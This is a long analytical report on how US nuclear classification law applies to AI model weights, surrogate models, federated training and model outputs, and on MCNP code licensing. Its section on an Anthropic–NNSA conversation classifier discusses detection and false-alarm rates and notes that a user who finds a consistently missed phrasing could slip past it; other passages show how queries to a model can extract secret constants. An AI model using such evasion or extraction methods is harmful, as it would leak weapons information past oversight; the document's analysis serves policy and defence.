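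The laboratory may at first treat the weights as a working paper. A derivative classifier must review them when they leave the group that made them, when 180 days have passed since the last change, or when the laboratory files them permanently. If no guide applies, the director of the Office of Classification has 30 days to point to existing guidance or 90 days to rule on new information. Meanwhile, the laboratory must protect the weights as at least Secret Restricted Data. Before 2018 the minimum was Confidential.

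Neither the Department of Energy nor the Defense Department seems to have published guidance on how to classify a trained model, although an unpublished guide may exist. The closest public document is a March 30, 2026 notice from the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees secrecy rules across the government from within the National Archives. ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system that connects to the internet or to any environment not accredited for that information. The notice distinguishes "closed" systems, which stay fixed after deployment, from "open" ones, which may update their "internal parameters" as new information arrives, but it gives no rule for the updated parameters. It is based on the executive orders for ordinary classified and sensitive information, so it does not interpret the Atomic Energy Act.

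Even without guidance, a reviewer could do better than read a sample of the model's answers. The laboratory has both the weights and the secret documents, so it could run the test that Cooper and colleagues designed on every page of the training set. A high score would prove that the weights contain Restricted Data, but a low score would not clear them, because the model might still give the same facts in other words. As long as no test can clear a model, the safest rule, and probably the only workable one, is to give the weights the highest classification of anything in the training set, even if only one page has that classification.

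Developers who plan ahead can limit the damage with low-rank adaptation, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and stores all the changes from training in a separate, much smaller file. The computer combines the two when the model runs. The small file resembles the classified addendum that the regulation recommends for documents. Only that file needs classified storage, and the original model can stay on ordinary machines. The method does not show a reviewer which secrets the small file holds, but it keeps them out of the original weights.

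### A model that learned only from a classified code's output

Weapons laboratories also have reason to train models on numerical data rather than text. Engineers often replace a slow simulation with a surrogate, a model trained on many examples of the simulation's inputs and results until it can predict the results directly. The extraction studies have little bearing on surrogates, which contain no memorized text. A surrogate can still reveal a secret, because it is designed to reproduce the simulation's results.

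Suppose a surrogate trained on a classified code's output predicts the fraction of neutrons that pass through a slab with an error of 5%. A user can estimate the secret absorption figure by taking the logarithm of the predicted fraction and dividing by the slab's thickness. The estimate is off by about 2.5% for a 4 cm slab and only about 1% for a 10 cm slab. A surrogate can therefore reveal a constant more accurately than it predicts the quantity it was trained to predict, so officials can't decide that it is harmless merely because it is too crude for design work.

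Restricting the output gives only limited protection. For example, a surrogate might answer only yes or no to whether at least 10% of the neutrons get through a given thickness, with the true answer changing from yes to no at 4.605 cm. A user who starts with the range from 0 to 10 cm and repeatedly asks about the midpoint of the remaining range will narrow the threshold to a 0.01 cm interval after ten questions. That gives the absorption figure to within about 0.2%, if the surrogate is accurate near the threshold.

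The regulation is easier to apply to a surrogate model than to a fine-tuned chatbot. A surrogate that reproduces the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion is in effect a compressed copy of a classified data library, so the presumption that covers the library should cover the model too. The answer is less certain for a surrogate trained on a classified code's results for a harmless problem, such as a blast wave in ordinary gas. If the laboratory could release those results, the weights should not reveal more than the results do. But under the 1990s ruling, descriptions of design codes are classified, and a close enough imitation might count as a description, particularly if it picks up adjustments that programmers made to match nuclear tests.

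### The model three laboratories trained together

In December 2025, Sandia Lab News described Chandler, the joint prototype of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The laboratories used federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data. After each round, software averaged the three updated sets of weights and sent the result back to the laboratories for the next round. Siva Rajamanickam, who led the project, said that commercial models often answer questions about the laboratories' work poorly because their developers have no access to the specialized data.

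This arrangement keeps each laboratory's data in place, but the weights can still reveal it, as the one-weight model shows. Suppose three laboratories privately measure the absorption figure and get 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52. Each trains a model on its own measurement, so the three weights are also 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, and the shared average is 0.50. Whoever runs the averaging sees all three weights, and therefore all three measurements. A laboratory that sees only the average can multiply it by three and subtract its own figure to get the sum of the other two, which is 1.02 for the laboratory that measured 0.48.

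In a model with billions of weights, the link between a weight and a document is much looser, and nobody could undo the average so easily. But the book studies show that the weights can still contain some text. The laboratories seem to know this, as their plans include further research to ensure that the model will not memorize or replicate the shared data "but still understand it".

The project therefore relies on the assumption that laboratories may share weights in cases where they would not share the data. The laboratories could still consider weights classified. Executives at all three signed a memorandum of understanding that covers data management and the transfer of weights, which they would hardly have needed if the weights were harmless. All three are weapons laboratories with cleared staff and approved machines. It is unclear from Sandia's account whether the prototype was trained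 on classified data.

If the laboratories use the method on Restricted Data, it will be hard to reconcile with the rule that a network must limit each item of weapon data to people who need that item. Averaging combines three laboratories' secrets into one item, so Aalok Mehta's objection to a single model for the whole Pentagon applies here too. Access controls on the file could not keep one laboratory's secrets from another's staff. Controls on the running model's answers might, but they depend on the model refusing reliably, and the tests on commercial chatbots show that refusals can be unreliable.

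### A model trained only on public data

The regulation applies to any person who generates matter that potentially contains Restricted Data, and its definition of "person" includes corporations, so it can apply to a commercial developer that has never handled a classified document. Under the regulation, information in the open literature may still be classified, because an unauthorized release doesn't declassify it. A model trained on most of the public web probably had some of that information in its training data. It might also combine unclassified facts into a classified whole, a possibility the compilation rules cover, or work out something that no one has published.

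The law treats leaked facts differently from facts that the model works out. A leaked government fact is already Restricted Data, so weights that contain it would be classified matter without any new ruling. But if a private party generates information that the government does not own, produce or control, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify it, in writing, and neither may delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, which need not give details but must protect both national security and the private party's interests.

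Often nobody could tell which rule applies. When a model gives a correct answer about a weapon, the answer may come from a leaked report, from textbook facts that the model happened to combine correctly, or from a guess. A cleared reviewer could recognize that the answer is right, but tracing its source would mean searching trillions of words of training text, and even a match would not prove that the answer came from that text.

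The status of privately generated information before the Secretary rules is also unclear. The born-secret reading of the Atomic Energy Act conflicts with the regulation, which says the department "may" classify such information, suggesting that it stays unclassified until someone decides. A regulation can't narrow a statute, but it shows how the department has understood its powers. The department also does not seem to have had AI developers in mind. In 2018 it wrote that very few private entities had access to Restricted Data, and gave as examples holders of its access permits and companies working on isotope separation.

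### The born-secret argument and its limits

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University make the most direct argument that the born-secret idea applies to AI. They argue that open weights might themselves be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear information from them. The weights, or perhaps only those responsible for the nuclear information, would have been classified from the moment training encoded it. If a company keeps the weights private and can stop the model from disclosing the information, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

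Their distinction fits the Atomic Energy Act's criminal provisions better than it fits the legal test for matter. The act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or reason to believe the data will be used to injure it. A company whose filters work communicates no Restricted Data. But a document locked in a safe is still classified, and by the same reasoning, private weights that contain Restricted Data are classified matter however good the filter is. The suggestion that only some weights might be secret also has a technical problem, because nobody can yet remove the nuclear facts from a large model without changing the rest of it.

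Zhang and Henderson cite the *Progressive* case as a precedent. Howard Morland, the freelance journalist who wrote the article on the hydrogen bomb, had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent about six months talking to officials, visiting weapons factories and museums, and reading the Congressional Record. The government conceded that much of his material was public, but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A language model that assembles scattered public facts into a new explanation does something very similar to what Morland did.

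Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory had reviewed a draft of the article for the magazine. In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recall finding serious technical errors and none of the sizes and proportions a designer would need. They thought that any well-qualified group would work out the ideas for itself, and that a country starting from the article would still need a development effort costing billions of dollars. One of the four nevertheless worried that publication might prompt some country to begin research it would not otherwise have started. On March 8, 1979, the government asked a federal court to stop the magazine from publishing the article, and the court issued a temporary restraining order the next day. The article came out about half a year later, after what was then the longest ban on a publication in American history.

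The case is a weak precedent for weights because the trial judge's preliminary injunction does not bind other courts. The judge could also read the article and compare it with the secrets it supposedly disclosed, whereas a judge asked to ban a set of weights would have to rely on experts to say what the model can produce, after how many attempts, and how often it gets the answer wrong. The government would probably find it easier to ban a particular output than the weights themselves.

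The timing would differ too. The act lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against someone who is about to break it, and in 1979 the government acted while the article was still a manuscript. An injunction after open weights are released would achieve little, because thousands of people may already have copies.

Zhang and Henderson also point out that once the judge in 1979 accepted that the information was dangerous, he more or less assumed that the magazine had "reason to believe" the article could do harm. The same logic could give AI developers a reason to test less and publish less about what they find. Anthropic warned in 2024 that models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in nuclear and other weapons fields, and a prosecutor might cite such a warning as proof that the company knew of the danger. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set thresholds in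 advance and tell developers how to check their models. They also doubt that restricting information is the right tool if an ordinary person with an AI model can reconstruct what the restrictions are meant to hide.

The ATOMIC Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, would address the testing of models but not the status of their weights. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), the bill would have the Energy Department's laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks before public release. It would cover developers that had spent $2 billion on AI in the previous five years or had used very large amounts of computing to train a model. Its definition of "AI nuclear incidents" includes generating Restricted Data. Cleared laboratory staff could recognize such an output, but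 most company employees could not. If the staff did recognize one, and the model had generated the information rather than repeating a leak, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could decide the classification of the company's weights.

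## Reviewing simulation outputs and text written by models

A laboratory has to classify a model's weights only once per version, but the model may produce thousands of answers a day, and each is a new document that could contain a secret. The weapons laboratories have faced a similar problem since the late 1950s, when their computers began printing far more numbers than anyone could read. They already had a procedure for reviewing documents one at a time, but they created a looser one for bulky computer output. The Department of Energy later ordered them to stop using the looser procedure.

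### How a derivative classifier decides

In derivative classification, a reviewer called a derivative classifier checks a document against a classification guide to see whether it contains information already ruled classified. The reviewer doesn't decide afresh whether a fact is dangerous. When the department revised its part of the Code of Federal Regulations in 2018, it changed the job title from "Restricted Data Classifier" to "Restricted Data Derivative Classifier" to make this clear.

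The Los Alamos handbook by Sinkula counts computer programs, their input, their output and visual displays as documents. A page of results from a weapons code therefore needs the same review as a typed report, and a paragraph that a language model writes on a screen would need it too.

At Los Alamos, a manager nominates each classifier in writing. Candidates need a Q clearance and expertise in the subject, and they must pass a test. Almost all are senior scientists or engineers. The appointment lists the subjects they may review, such as weapon design or gas centrifuges, and the organization whose documents they may handle. Under the Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), they can't delegate this authority, even to a colleague standing in for them.

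The handbook's decision procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The classifier checks that the subject falls within their written authority and their own expertise, and otherwise passes the document to someone else.
2. If the document may contain secrets of another agency or a foreign government, the classifier looks for a guide that covers those secrets.
3. The classifier compares the contents with the guide. This includes asking what a reader could infer from the document, and whether it would reveal a secret in combination with other unclassified information.
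4. If the guide lists the information as classified, the classifier assigns a level and category to the whole document, and separately to its title and abstract.
5. If the guide doesn't settle the matter, the classifier refers the document to the laboratory's Classification Office.
6. If the document is unclassified, the classifier considers whether it still needs protection as sensitive nuclear information.

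A fact can be classified even if no guide mentions it. If two topics in the guides describe the same information equally well but give different levels, the classifier uses the stricter one until somebody clarifies the guidance. A document takes the highest level and the highest category of anything in it, even if they come from different facts. For example, a report that contains Secret intelligence and Confidential Restricted Data becomes Secret Restricted Data. Somebody with an L clearance could read the intelligence on its own but not the report.

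Classifiers at Los Alamos cannot declassify a document or lower its classification level, and they have no authority over export control. They also generally cannot approve documents in classified subject areas for publication. The Classification Office does that and also reviews testimony to Congress.

An employee who disagrees with a decision can discuss it with the classifier, then appeal to the Classification Office. A challenge becomes formal when the employee puts it in writing and asks for a written reply, and it can then go up through the NNSA to the Department of Energy's Office of Classification. The employee can also write to that office directly at any time. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency that receives a challenge has 60 days to give an initial response, and the employee can appeal if 180 days pass without one. The final appeal goes to the director of the department's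 Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security. The regulation forbids retribution and says people with access are "encouraged and expected" to challenge classifications they think are wrong.

Classifiers face no penalty for a mistake if they stayed within their authority and read the guidance reasonably. Marking a document too high is also a mistake. But an unsure classifier probably has more reason to fear marking one too low, because that can release a secret, while marking it too high mainly inconveniences colleagues.

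### PARD, the category for output nobody had read

The review procedure assumes that someone can read the document. In the 1960s and 1970s, a scientist who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos might fill several boxes with printouts in a week. Bob Clark, a physicist who worked there until 1995, recalled that the boxes piled up in the hall and became a fire hazard, so the scientists set them out once a week and guards wheeled them to an incinerator. Most of the numbers were harmless, but a few were secret, and the laboratories did not have enough safes for all the printouts. Hoffman (2000), in *Lee Data Constraints Unclear*, reports that the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Energy Department, devised handling rules for such material called Protect as Restricted Data, or PARD.

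PARD was a handling category for output that nobody had yet reviewed. *Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified* (Broad, 2000) quotes a 1995 Los Alamos manual that justified the category by "the high volume of output and the low density of potentially classified data". Staff had to keep PARD printouts inside the secure area but could leave them on a desk overnight, whereas secret documents had to go into a safe. The laboratory carefully recorded the destruction of secret documents but kept no such records for PARD printouts.

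Reading a sample would not have solved the problem. Suppose 10 pages in a printout of 100,000 contain secrets. A reviewer who reads 1,000 pages chosen at random has a 1% chance of seeing any particular one of the ten. The chance of missing all ten is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so the reviewer would usually report that the printout was clean.

As printouts gave way to disks and tapes, the laboratories applied the PARD ("Protect as Restricted Data") label to electronic files as well. Ray Holmer, an Energy Department official responsible for computer security, said the department had meant it only for paper. Los Alamos ranked the files on its computers by number, with unclassified files at level 3, PARD at 5, Confidential Restricted Data at 6 and Secret Restricted Data at 9. An unreviewed file with the dimensions of a warhead could therefore have weaker protection than a reviewed file with a minor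 secret.

The department treated everything on a classified network as classified until a review showed that it was not, so nobody could legally move a PARD file to an unclassified computer without having it reviewed first. But the network let files through based on their labels, which users could apparently change. According to Hoffman, prosecution exhibits in the case against Wen Ho Lee suggest that he relabeled PARD files as unclassified so that the network would transfer them.

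The Lee case also exposed a legal weakness in treating unreviewed output as classified. The indictment described the files as Secret and Confidential Restricted Data, but reviewers had assigned those levels only in 1999, after the laboratory fired Lee. Holmer said the department knew the files were classified because they came out of a classified computer, but he also said, "Legally, we can't call it classified until it's undergone a classification review." No court settled whether unreviewed output counted as Restricted Data for the most serious charges, because Lee pleaded guilty to a single count. Pincus (2001), in *Nuclear Arms Data Get New Classification*, writes that the case collapsed partly because other weapons scientists who reviewed the PARD material thought it less important than the government had claimed.

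The department had wanted to drop PARD before the case, but the laboratories resisted. The Department of Energy's *Classified Information Systems Security Manual* (August 1999) restricted the label to printed output and set June 30, 2002 as the last day for using it. Until then, it required the same information on computers to be treated as Secret Restricted Data. Los Alamos and Livermore had asked for the extra time to classify old data and copy it to media such as compact disks. By 2000, according to a Los Alamos spokesman, staff had created no new PARD in years.

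Pincus reports that the department planned a new category, Sigma 16, for design specifications that would let someone reproduce a working weapon. The specifications would have had a custodian, an access list and regular inventories. Sigma 16 was not among the categories that the department kept or abolished when it reorganized them in 2011, so it may never have taken effect. It could not have replaced PARD, because a classifier has to recognize a design specification before putting it in a stricter category.

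### The present rule on output from classified systems

Section 1045.145 of the Code of Federal Regulations now covers output from a classified computer system that carries a Restricted Data marking. Output needs no further review if it is a final product that an authorized person has reviewed and marked, or a properly marked working paper. All other output must go to review. The section refers readers to section 1045.30 for the procedure, but 1045.30 contains only definitions. The procedure is in 1045.125, so the reference is probably a drafting error.

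The exemption for working papers lets a laboratory keep output that nobody has read, as PARD did, but on stricter terms. The table compares the last PARD rules with the rules for working papers.

| | PARD printout, 1999 rules | Working paper, current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Paper only | Any, including electronic files |
| Who applies the marking | A user with special training | Whoever creates it |
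| Protection | A locked cabinet or locked room in a secure area was enough | Highest level and category it could contain |
| When review is due | Before it went to another site | When it leaves the group that made it, after 180 days without changes, or on permanent filing |

Under the current rules, a group that doesn't want to review a large printout has about six months to use and destroy it. PARD had no such deadline, although managers were supposed to keep the accumulation to a minimum. Neither set of rules makes it easier to find the secret numbers among many harmless ones.

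### What the rules mean for a model's answers

Language models could bring back the problem of volume that led to PARD. A model on a classified network that writes 50 tokens a second, or about 37 words, without stopping would produce roughly 3.2 million words a day. A reviewer who reads 200 words a minute for eight hours gets through 96,000, so the laboratory would need 34 full-time reviewers to keep up with that one stream of text. Many of the answers could stay on the classified network as working papers, and the laboratory could delete most of them within 180 days. Answers that people want to keep, publish or move would still need review.

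Suppose a physicist asks a model trained on Restricted Data to explain radiation shielding for an undergraduate lecture. The subject is unclassified, but the answer comes from a classified system, so the physicist can't simply copy it to an unclassified laptop. Because the lecture is public, the Classification Office has to review the answer. Most of the text would be easy to clear, but the model might illustrate the point with a number it learned from secret documents, such as the absorption figure of 0.5 per centimeter in the earlier example, if that figure were classified. A human author can usually say where a number came from, but a model's account may be wrong, so the reviewer would have to check every specific value against the guide. The reviewer would have much less to worry about if the laboratory used a model that had never trained on classified data and gave it no classified documents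 for the task.

The second difficulty is that an answer can combine unclassified facts into a classified one. In the slab example, the thickness might be in the user's question and the fraction of neutrons that gets through in the model's reply. This is classification by association, and if each part of the document is marked separately, both the question and the reply must carry the classification of the combination. The reviewer therefore has to see the whole conversation, because someone who sees only the paragraph the user wants to export could miss the link. If the answer is a long collection of similar facts, the stricter rules on compilation apply.

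A correct answer from a public chatbot is harder to deal with. Suppose a user asks about a weapon and the reply includes a classified fact. The company's employees can't classify the reply, because derivative classifiers must be appointed by an agency and have access to its guides. Yet under the regulation, anyone who generates matter that may contain Restricted Data and is intended for public release must have the department review it first. Taken literally, this might cover a chatbot's replies about nuclear weapons. The department could not review each reply while the user waits, and the regulation gives no separate procedure for text that a machine writes on request.

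### Why officials neither confirm nor deny

Cleared experts could recognize when a model's reply is correct, but the Department of Energy forbids them to tell the public. The department's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would let an uncleared person find classified information, or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. The policy applies to publicly available material, which would include a chatbot transcript posted online. Reading the transcript is not a comment, but if a Los Alamos physicist prints it and ticks the correct figure, the printout needs a classification review and may become classified.

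The policy covers errors as well as correct answers. Suppose a chatbot gives four different values for a secret quantity in four conversations, and one of them is right. An official who denied the three wrong values to reassure the public would reveal that the fourth is correct. The bulletin warns that even "no comment" can reveal a secret if officials say it only when a claim is true, and suggests a reply that covers the whole subject, such as "We do not comment on this type of information."

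Officials may still discuss facts that they know to be unclassified, and the department can make exceptions for reasons such as safety or public health. It may also tell people who submit documents for review what the review found. An AI company could submit a transcript to learn whether it is classified, but the department would have to be careful about repeated requests. If a company submitted the same answer with ten different numbers and learned that only one version was classified, it would have a good idea of the correct number.

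Under the policy, AI developers can't rely on officials to check their models' answers in public. If someone publishes an alarming answer that is completely wrong, the department will usually not say so. Testing in private avoids part of the problem. Starting in April 2024, NNSA experts tried to get nuclear weapons information out of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the company believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

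### The classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA

The testing did lead to a tool that Anthropic could describe publicly. After a year of tests, the NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used them to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email, and announced it in August 2025.

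The NNSA and Anthropic could not test the classifier on real examples, because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic instead generated artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels of harmful or harmless. This fits the no-comment policy well, because the agency could confirm that a prompt was worrying without telling the company whether any technical statement was true.

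The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, so the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed made up 3.8% of the whole test, which means about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts. That suggests about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 harmless ones.

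If a test of 80 harmless prompts produces no false alarms, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.75%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

Small differences in the false alarm rate matter because real attempts are rare. Suppose users hold 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 about building a weapon. The classifier would probably catch nine or ten of the weapon conversations. With a false alarm rate of 3.75%, it would also flag 375 harmless ones, and even a rate of 0.1% would produce 10 false alarms, as many as there were real attempts. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

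Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real conversations, and it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers were deliberately writing worrying prompts as part of their job, and Anthropic did not publish a detection rate for real users.

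If the classifier had an independent 94.8% chance of detecting each of ten attempts, the chance that at least one got through would be 41%, since 0.948^10 is about 0.59. But the chance that all ten escaped notice would be practically zero. The classifier would therefore be much better at identifying a persistent user for closer inspection than at stopping every dangerous answer. This calculation is optimistic if the user finds a phrasing that the classifier consistently misses, because the attempts are then no longer independent.

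The classifier judges whether a conversation resembles weapons development, so however accurate it is, it does not make classification decisions. A derivative classifier is a person who judges whether a document contains a fact listed in a classification guide. The automated classifier may flag a conversation in which a user asks how to build a bomb and is refused, although the conversation contains no secret. It would probably not flag a reply about shielding a hospital wall that included a classified absorption figure. A cleared reviewer with the right guide could recognize the figure, but would first have to see the reply.

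## How MCNP is licensed, distributed and updated

The public release of MCNP contains no classified information, so the government controls the code by deciding, person by person, who may have a copy. Anyone outside Los Alamos has to request it from the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. RSICC has distributed nuclear software since 1962, and MCNP is its most ordered package.

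### One request, from registration to download

Suppose a French graduate student at an American university wants to calculate the shielding for a hospital treatment room. The student registers with RSICC, giving a full name, the university's postal address, residency status and every citizenship. The email address must belong to the university, and RSICC does not accept Gmail or similar accounts, according to its director, Timothy Valentine, in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2023). RSICC will not register anyone to use software outside the country where their organization is located.

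The student then selects MCNP and writes an end-use statement. RSICC (2026) rejects statements that mention only research, training or education. The student must name the type of calculation and its application, for example radiation doses behind the concrete wall of a treatment room. The statement must be in the first person, because the regulators want to know what this user needs the code for, not what the university does. Applicants must also declare any work on the nuclear fuel cycle, ship propulsion or space, since federal rules restrict those uses even for people working in the United States.

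RSICC staff check the university against federal lists of organizations that may not receive US technology. The request also has to pass an export control review and a nonproliferation review. The procedure depends on the student's citizenship. MCNP falls under Part 810, a Department of Energy rule on sharing nuclear technology with foreigners, and an appendix to that rule lists the countries whose citizens can generally receive the code. France is on the list, but if the student also held a passport from an unlisted country, the department's nonproliferation office would have to approve the request and might allow only limited access.

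A well-prepared student request for MCNP takes about two weeks, or longer in the late summer rush before classes. Nuclear engineering programs at US universities pay nothing. In fiscal 2023, other customers without government sponsorship paid $950 for an ordinary request and $1,188 for one that needed federal approval.

Before receiving the code, the student accepts a license and an export control agreement. The 2018 version of RSICC's *Single-User Software License for MCNP® Software Code* allows only the named person to use the software, only for the stated purpose, and only while at the same organization. The student may make a backup but no other copies. The license allows the user to modify the software, but only the copyright owner has the right to make derivative works. Presumably, users may adapt their own copy but not publish the result. Under the export agreement, the student may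 not take the code home to France. Researchers who work in several countries can apply for a license that names each foreign site, and RSICC reviews every site separately.

RSICC now delivers its software by download, although its notice for the latest MCNP release still describes a USB stick. If the student wants to run the code on the university's computing cluster, every system administrator who could open the files must obtain a license for the same version, though this license does not let them run the code. The cluster's operator must check each user's license and send RSICC a list of users every November. Companies may use a commercial cloud if it is in the United States and meets the Pentagon's security requirements for sensitive unclassified data.

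Once the student has a copy, RSICC cannot see what they calculate with it. It relies on signed promises and its own records. The FBI, federal prosecutors and the Energy Department's inspector general have used those records in investigations of RSICC's customers. Valentine mentions these investigations in the same slides that credit RSICC with distributing more than 150,000 packages "without issue". The phrase probably refers to how RSICC handled the requests, because the center cannot know what all the recipients did.

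### Source code, executables and data files

Programmers write MCNP as source code, which people can read and edit. A compiler translates it into an executable, a file of instructions that a computer can run. *MCNP6 Developments* (Rising, 2025) reports that the source code, with its utilities and the scripts for compiling it, is about 500,000 lines long. A user with only the executable can change the input deck and the data library but, in practice, not the solver. With the source code, a user can also see how every method works, change the physics, connect the program to other solvers and compile it for any computer. Experts can partly reconstruct a program from its executable, but this is slow and does not recover the names and comments that make the source readable.

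Everyone who requests the source code, including US citizens, must explain why they want it, or they receive only the executable. The NNSA must also approve requests from anyone who is not a US person, so Los Alamos National Laboratory advises non-US citizens to ask for the executable if they want to avoid delays. Most lose little by doing so, because the executable does the same calculations and a user such as a student designing a treatment room has no reason to rewrite the solver.

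RSICC used to include the nuclear data files with the code, but for version 6.3.1 it sends instructions for downloading them from a Los Alamos website. Neither laboratory seems to have explained the change. It was probably made because the files hold cross sections that are already public, and so don't need a license, and because they change on a different schedule from the program. In the summer of 2025, Los Alamos released files based on a new edition of the national cross section library, and a user found that MCNP would not run with the new platinum data when it tracked neutrons and photons together. The Nuclear Criticality Safety Program's *FY2025 4th Quarter Reports* (2025), from the Energy Department program that works to prevent accidental chain reactions, describe a plan to release corrected files within weeks. Los Alamos could post these on its website without asking thousands of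 license holders to order a new package.

### The server for people who may not hold a copy

Suppose the student has a Chinese classmate on the same project. China is not on the list, so RSICC normally can't send the classmate a copy, but it can offer an account on a closed server at Oak Ridge. FedScoop's *Cloud server an avenue for foreign nationals to use certain U.S. nuclear codes* describes how the server worked in its early days, after the NNSA funded it in 2014.

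The user writes an input deck, uploads it, runs MCNP on the server and reads the results. The server holds only executables, which RSICC built so that stolen copies would not run on any other computer. It accepts only plain text files, locks out users who try to upload anything else, and is not connected to the laboratory's other computers. RSICC keeps a copy of every input and output file and tells users so.

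About a year after the server opened, 80 people had accounts. They included two Russians who were estimating radiation doses to people living near Chernobyl, and members of ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor. ITER had chosen MCNP as its design tool, but some of its staff had previously had to send their input decks to Oak Ridge for somebody else to run, so a single typing error could mean a long wait. With an account, they could see the error message and correct the deck themselves.

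Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought the government had not shown enough need for the server, and that letting graduate students "fiddle around with advanced reactor design" was not a good enough reason. He said MCNP was not a complete weapon design tool, but some calculations with it could support weapon work, so the fewer people who had access, the better. Valentine replied that nobody was likely to do anything illicit on a system where staff could read all the files.

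That reply is convincing if somebody reads them. Reading them would be manageable for 80 users, because an input deck reveals a lot. A user could disguise part of a problem, but could not leave out the geometry and still get a useful answer. Lyman's objection is stronger for users who have alternatives, but whether those users get access also matters less. Sara Pozzi, who taught radiation shielding at the University of Michigan, said that some foreign students in her class had used Geant4, an open-source program that often gives similar results but takes much longer. Valentine noted that the Russians had their own codes similar to MCNP.

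RSICC still offers cloud access to people from unlisted countries, case by case. In fiscal 2023, a request for this access cost $1,746, nearly twice the ordinary fee. RSICC forbids other clusters to admit anyone approved only for its own server.

### How many copies are in circulation

In a February 2024 talk, Valentine reported that RSICC had distributed over 26,000 copies of MCNP since 2010. An updated version of the talk that December, Valentine (2024), *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, put the figure at over 28,000.

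| Fiscal year | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 403 | 369 | 307 | 603 | 1,682 |
| 2024 | 1,216 | 732 | 527 | 554 | 3,029 |

RSICC sent out three times as many copies of MCNP in October to December 2023 as in the same months of 2022, probably mainly because MCNP 6.3 had become available on August 29.

RSICC distributed 423 copies from April to June 2025, according to the Nuclear Criticality Safety Program's *NCSP Quarterly Progress Report (FY-2025 Q3)* (2025), and 602 from July to September. The combined total was about 5% lower than in the same months of 2024. By the end of September, the total since 2010 must have passed 29,000. The program also counts copies sent to universities. Its monthly figures for fiscal 2025 add up to 915, but the printed total is 815, and the previous quarter's report has the same discrepancy of 100. The monthly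 figures peak in February and September, near the start of the two semesters, so many of these copies probably go to students taking a course.

*Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024), a conference paper by the center, puts the total at over 23,000 copies. About half went to US universities and to organizations that RSICC's government sponsors support, and over 22% went to other domestic users. Foreign organizations received over 27%, or more than 6,000 copies.

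There are more copies of MCNP than people who have one, because each license covers one version. Someone who has used MCNP since 2010 and ordered every major release would account for at least four copies.

### Versions, variants and old copies

Los Alamos created MCNP in 1977 by combining several older Monte Carlo codes for neutrons and photons, and first released it through RSICC in 1983 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2021). The code later split into two branches, MCNP5 and MCNPX, which the laboratory merged into MCNP6. The main releases of the merged code came in July 2013 (6.1), April 2018 (6.2), February 2023 (6.3) and May 2025 (6.3.1), according to Rising. RSICC has to package and test each release before the public can get it, and it made 6.3.1 available only in September 2025, according to the laboratory's news page. *MCNP® Code Version 6.3.2 Theory & User Manual* (Kulesza, Adams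 and colleagues, 2026) appeared in May 2026, but RSICC's ordering page still offers 6.3.1.

Part 810 applies to every version of MCNP, however old. A license for MCNP5 does not cover MCNP 6.1, so a user who wants a newer version must submit a new request with a new end-use statement and, unless exempt, pay again. RSICC can therefore check the user's employer, citizenship and purpose with each release. But some users may put off upgrading and keep working with errors that Los Alamos has already fixed. Version 6.3.1, for example, corrected a fault that could produce negative absorption rates in calculations of how nuclear fuel changes as it burns.

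Users can keep an old version of MCNP when a new one appears. RSICC also archives earlier versions and supplies them on request, since a company may need to repeat a calculation with the version it originally used. However, the license ends when the user leaves the organization. Before RSICC processes another request from that person, it requires photographs of the broken DVDs and a statement that they have deleted the software. Someone who never makes another request would not face this check.

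The same control applies to modified versions. If a university group obtains the source code and adds a better method for tracking photons, its version is still under Part 810, and the group may not share it, even with a neighboring laboratory. Companion tools can fall outside this control if Los Alamos writes them as separate programs. The laboratory's open-source software includes MCNPTools, which processes MCNP's output, and CGMF, which simulates the particles that fission releases.

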